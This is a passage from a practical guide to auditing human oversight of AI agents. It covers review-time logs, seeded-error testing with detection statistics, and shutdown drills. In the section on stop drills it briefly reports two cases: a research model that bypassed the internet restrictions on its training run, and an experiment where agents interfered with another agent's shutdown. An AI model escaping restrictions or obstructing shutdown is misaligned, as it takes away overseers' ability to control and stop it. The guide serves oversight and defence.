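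A clean register doesn't show that the named people oversee anything. A firm that expects an audit can also spread one executive's deployments among junior staff the week before, so auditors should check when the names last changed.

### Ask without notice

Auditors then ask the owner what a deployment does and whom it could harm, what changed last month, and how she would stop it. She can prepare for the first question by reading the register once. The second is harder to prepare for, and auditors can check her answer against the change log. For the third, they should ask her to show them the control that stops the deployment rather than describe it.

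The named person may consult her records, since nobody can memorise 40 systems, but she should find each answer within a few minutes. Auditors could ask about all four high-harm deployments and eight chosen at random from the other 36. If she had lost track of ten of those 36, a sample of eight would include at least one of the ten 95% of the time, compared with 64% for a sample of three.

Overseers need a more detailed test. Reid and colleagues suggest picking completed pieces of work and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. Auditors would then score how accurate the account was and how long it took.

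An owner may answer questions fluently and still approve whatever arrives on her desk. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose testing for this by slipping flawed proposals into the decisions a company reserves for humans and counting how many the humans override. In a trial they cite, each person's AI agent was covertly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Auditors could send the chief operating officer a launch paper for a fictitious agent that has no safe default, and see whether she asks about the missing default.

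### Compare logged time with the time the task needs

Auditors can check the reviewer's log against her daily limit on approvals. They should measure how long a proper review takes by timing a competent colleague who reviews a sample without a queue, because the firm's own figure may come from people who already rush.

They should also look at the spread of review times, because an average can hide rushed reviews. Suppose the claims approver's log shows an average of two minutes per claim, which is how long a proper review takes. If she spent eight minutes on each of 30 claims and 30 seconds on each of the other 120, four-fifths of the claims got only a quarter of the time they needed.

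There is some evidence that shorter reviews are worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect.

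Long reviews prove less, since a file can stay open while the reviewer is away. Tracking keystrokes would not solve this. In the same experiment, people who resolved the defect spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The better reviewers were probably reading and thinking, but software that flags inactivity would have reported them as idle.

### What the logs can measure

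In an August 2026 paper for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list six measures for a team that approves agents' work, but each measure misses something.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age: how long items have been waiting | Work is arriving faster than people can review it | Whether the reviews are any good; careless approval keeps the queue short |
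| Approvals per hour | A pace at which nobody could read the files | Whether a slower pace is careful, or whether the items were hard |
| Time per item | Clicks without reading | Whether the reviewer was reading while the file was open |
| Escalation rate: how often reviewers pass a case to someone else | A sudden change in difficulty or confidence | Whether a reviewer with few escalations is skilled or indifferent |
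| Override rate: how often reviewers reject the system's answer | A reviewer who never disagrees | Whether the system is good or the reviewer inattentive |
| Seeded-error detection | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | How they do on kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

Under the paper's rule for these measures, the firm sets a maximum load for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system must slow the agents, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers.

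Auditors can test the rule by checking the busiest days in the log. If the claims approver signed off all 60 refusals on a day when she had time for 40, the rule isn't being enforced. They should also check whether someone raised the maximum that morning.

Queue age, or how long flagged transcripts wait for review, matters most in a surge. According to Pistillo and colleagues, each week people at Anthropic review about 50 of the transcripts that its monitors flag. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take about 100 weeks. The company could presumably review faster in an emergency, but an auditor would want to see that tested.

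### Plant errors

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to misread. Suppose the claims approver reviews 1,400 items in a month and correctly overrides 14 of them, or 1%. If she catches 90% of errors, the system made about 16 and she missed two. If she catches only 30%, it made about 47 and she missed 33. Her override rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an estimate of the share of errors she catches.

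Seeded errors provide that estimate. American airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester already knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable test, run or made public by anyone, of the human reviewers behind AI companies' monitors. *Human review*, by the British data protection regulator (ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for firms.

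A useful test needs some care in its design:

- The planted items should look real but use fictitious customers, and the software should block them before they take effect.
- They should be rare, because people find errors more easily when errors are common. One in a day's 70 items is reasonable.
- Some should enter before any automated screening. If the software passes on 80% of serious errors and the reviewer catches 90% of those, together they catch only 72%.
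- The test should include sound items, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) shows why a test of a reviewer should include defect-free items as well as defective ones. It compared AI models as reviewers of scientific code, using planted defects and 69 defect-free changes. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the defect-free changes. The three models that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most defect-free changes.

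#### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors. Her score is 90%, but luck strongly affects the score in such a small test. The exact 95% interval for her true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%, so the result is consistent with her missing almost no errors or nearly a third of them. If her true rate were 68%, she would score 18 or better about one time in 40, and if it were 99%, she would score 18 or worse about as rarely.

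Even a perfect score on a test of 20 gives a confidence interval that starts at 83%, so a test that size cannot support a claim of 95% detection. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a result that a reviewer with a true detection rate of 95% or lower would achieve at most 5% of the time. If the reviewer misses nothing, a test of 59 is enough, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is at most 0.05.

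| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Chance that a reviewer who really catches 98% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |

The last column shows that a very good reviewer would fail the smallest test, with 59 items, more often than she passed it. At one planted error per working day, planting 59 takes about 12 weeks and planting 153 takes about seven months. A firm can finish sooner by pooling several reviewers' results, but that tests the team as a whole, so one weak reviewer may go unnoticed.

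Small tests are much better at exposing a bad reviewer than at certifying a good one. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors would catch 15 or fewer out of 20 in only about one test in 400, so a score of 15 is strong evidence of a problem.

These calculations treat every planted error as equally hard to find, which is rarely true. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of people who resolved the hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An approver might catch every wrong amount and miss every unfair refusal, so the firm should report each kind of error separately. A claim of 95% detection for one kind of error needs at least 59 planted errors of that kind.

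Planted errors probably overstate everyday performance too, because people who suspect a test behave differently. This effect may wear off quickly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a sound task came between. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to space planted errors irregularly over months instead of putting 20 into one afternoon.

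A questionnaire can't replace the test, because people who failed to resolve a defect still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

### Run a stop drill

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models bypassed the internet restrictions on its training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to Pistillo and colleagues, monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another 2.5 hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company's explanation that the run did not stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

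Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI already had a rule for likely breaches of critical security boundaries. Under the rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule may not have covered this training run. A drill beforehand could have shown whether staff knew when it applied.

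A drill should therefore time each stage separately: fault to alert, alert to person, person to decision, and decision to the agent's last action. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a practical version. A test agent carries out several harmless simulated changes. Halfway through, while a message to a supplier and an account update are still queued, an authorised employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone else then checks whether the queued actions and any delegated tasks stopped, whether the agent's credentials no longer work, and whether the logs recorded it all.

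The check on queued actions matters because a payment instruction may still be pending in another system after the agent has stopped, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out.

Agents that work together should be tested together in the shutdown drill, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes an experiment with 17 models in which AI agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent test runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The researchers built those situations for the experiment, so the figures do not predict how a firm's invoice agents would behave. However, testing one agent at a time could not reveal this problem.

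The drill also has to test whether the person on duty has the authority to stop the system. A night-shift engineer may know the command and still wait for permission from someone who is asleep. Financial Express reports that Oren Perez, in a paper on 1,213 AI incidents, found that about 80% had no usable way to stop the system. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical.

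At least one drill should be run at night while the owner is on leave. An invoice agent that makes one payment every ten seconds will make 24 payments if the daytime team takes four minutes to stop it, and 150 if the deputy takes 25 minutes at night. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) bases the standard on how quickly serious consequences arrive, so the firm should work out in advance how many wrong payments it could recover and use that number to set the time limit for stopping the agent.

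The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies whether they had run at least one full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. Once a year seems a sensible minimum for deployments that could cause serious harm, with another drill after any change to the controls. Some drills should begin with a planted, unannounced fault, because a drill that begins with an order to stop does not test whether anyone would have noticed the fault.

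### Write the justification

The firm can now explain on one page why an owner can oversee a given number of deployments, much as FINRA requires brokers to record why one supervisor can cover two offices. EDPS (2026) also calls for human oversight to be clearly defined and properly documented, with more formal processes where the risk is higher. The owner and the head of risk should both sign the page.

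The two examples below are invented. One is for the chief operating officer with the four overseers described earlier, and the other is for a finance director at another firm.

| | Chief operating officer | Finance director |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 40: 4 high-harm, 12 medium-harm and 24 low-harm | 6: 2 high-harm and 4 medium-harm, all on one model |
| Who does the daily work | Four overseers with ten deployments each | The finance director |
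| Hours needed each week | 6 for her; 14.3 for each overseer | 12, before any live escalations |
| Hours available each week | 10 in her diary, or 7 at the 70% ceiling; 24.5 for each overseer | "As required"; her diary shows 3, or 2.1 at the ceiling |
| Surge plan | Each overseer has 4 urgent deployments and starts the last case within 15 minutes; the other 24 can wait safely | Call the supplier's help desk |
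| Deputies | Two colleagues cover for each overseer; a second executive can halt all 40 | One, who left in August |
| Questions without notice | Correct for 11 of 12 deployments | Could show how to stop 2 of 6 |
| Seeded errors | The overseers caught 122 of 124 and wrongly rejected 3 of 60 sound items | No test; she cites an override rate of 0.4% |
| Stop drill | 4 minutes by day and 9 at night during her leave; the limit is 10 | 50 minutes by day, mostly waiting for the IT department; no night drill |
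| Result | Passes | Fails |

The chief operating officer passes with 40 deployments because other people do most of the work, and the tests show it. Planting one error a week for each overseer produced the 124 errors in 31 weeks. The team missed two, which is the most it could miss and still support a claim of 95% detection. She still has to find out why she got one answer wrong.

The finance director fails the test with only six deployments. At the 70% ceiling, 12 hours of work require about 17 hours a week, nearly six times what she has. The firm could free half her week, but it would probably do better to give the daily work to an overseer, who could fit it into 24.5 hours. It must also name a new deputy and give both of them the power to stop the systems without the IT department. Until then, it should pause the two high-harm deployments or find them another owner.

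Both pages will go out of date, so each should list the events that require a new one:

- the owner gains a deployment, or an existing one gains new permissions or affects a new group of people;
- a deployment's volume or escalations rise by a quarter;
- a supplier replaces a model that several deployments share;
- the owner, an overseer or a deputy changes jobs, leaves or loses hours;
- reviewers exceed their maximum load on more than two days in a month;
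- a serious incident occurs, or someone fails a seeded-error test or a stop drill;
- twelve months pass without any of these.

Software can enforce the list. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe, for every research job that uses agents. A firm's launch software could similarly refuse any new deployment whose owner has no current justification. When a justification expires, the software can alert the head of risk and block new permissions until someone has repeated the tests, but it should not immediately switch off existing deployments, because a sudden stop can also do harm.
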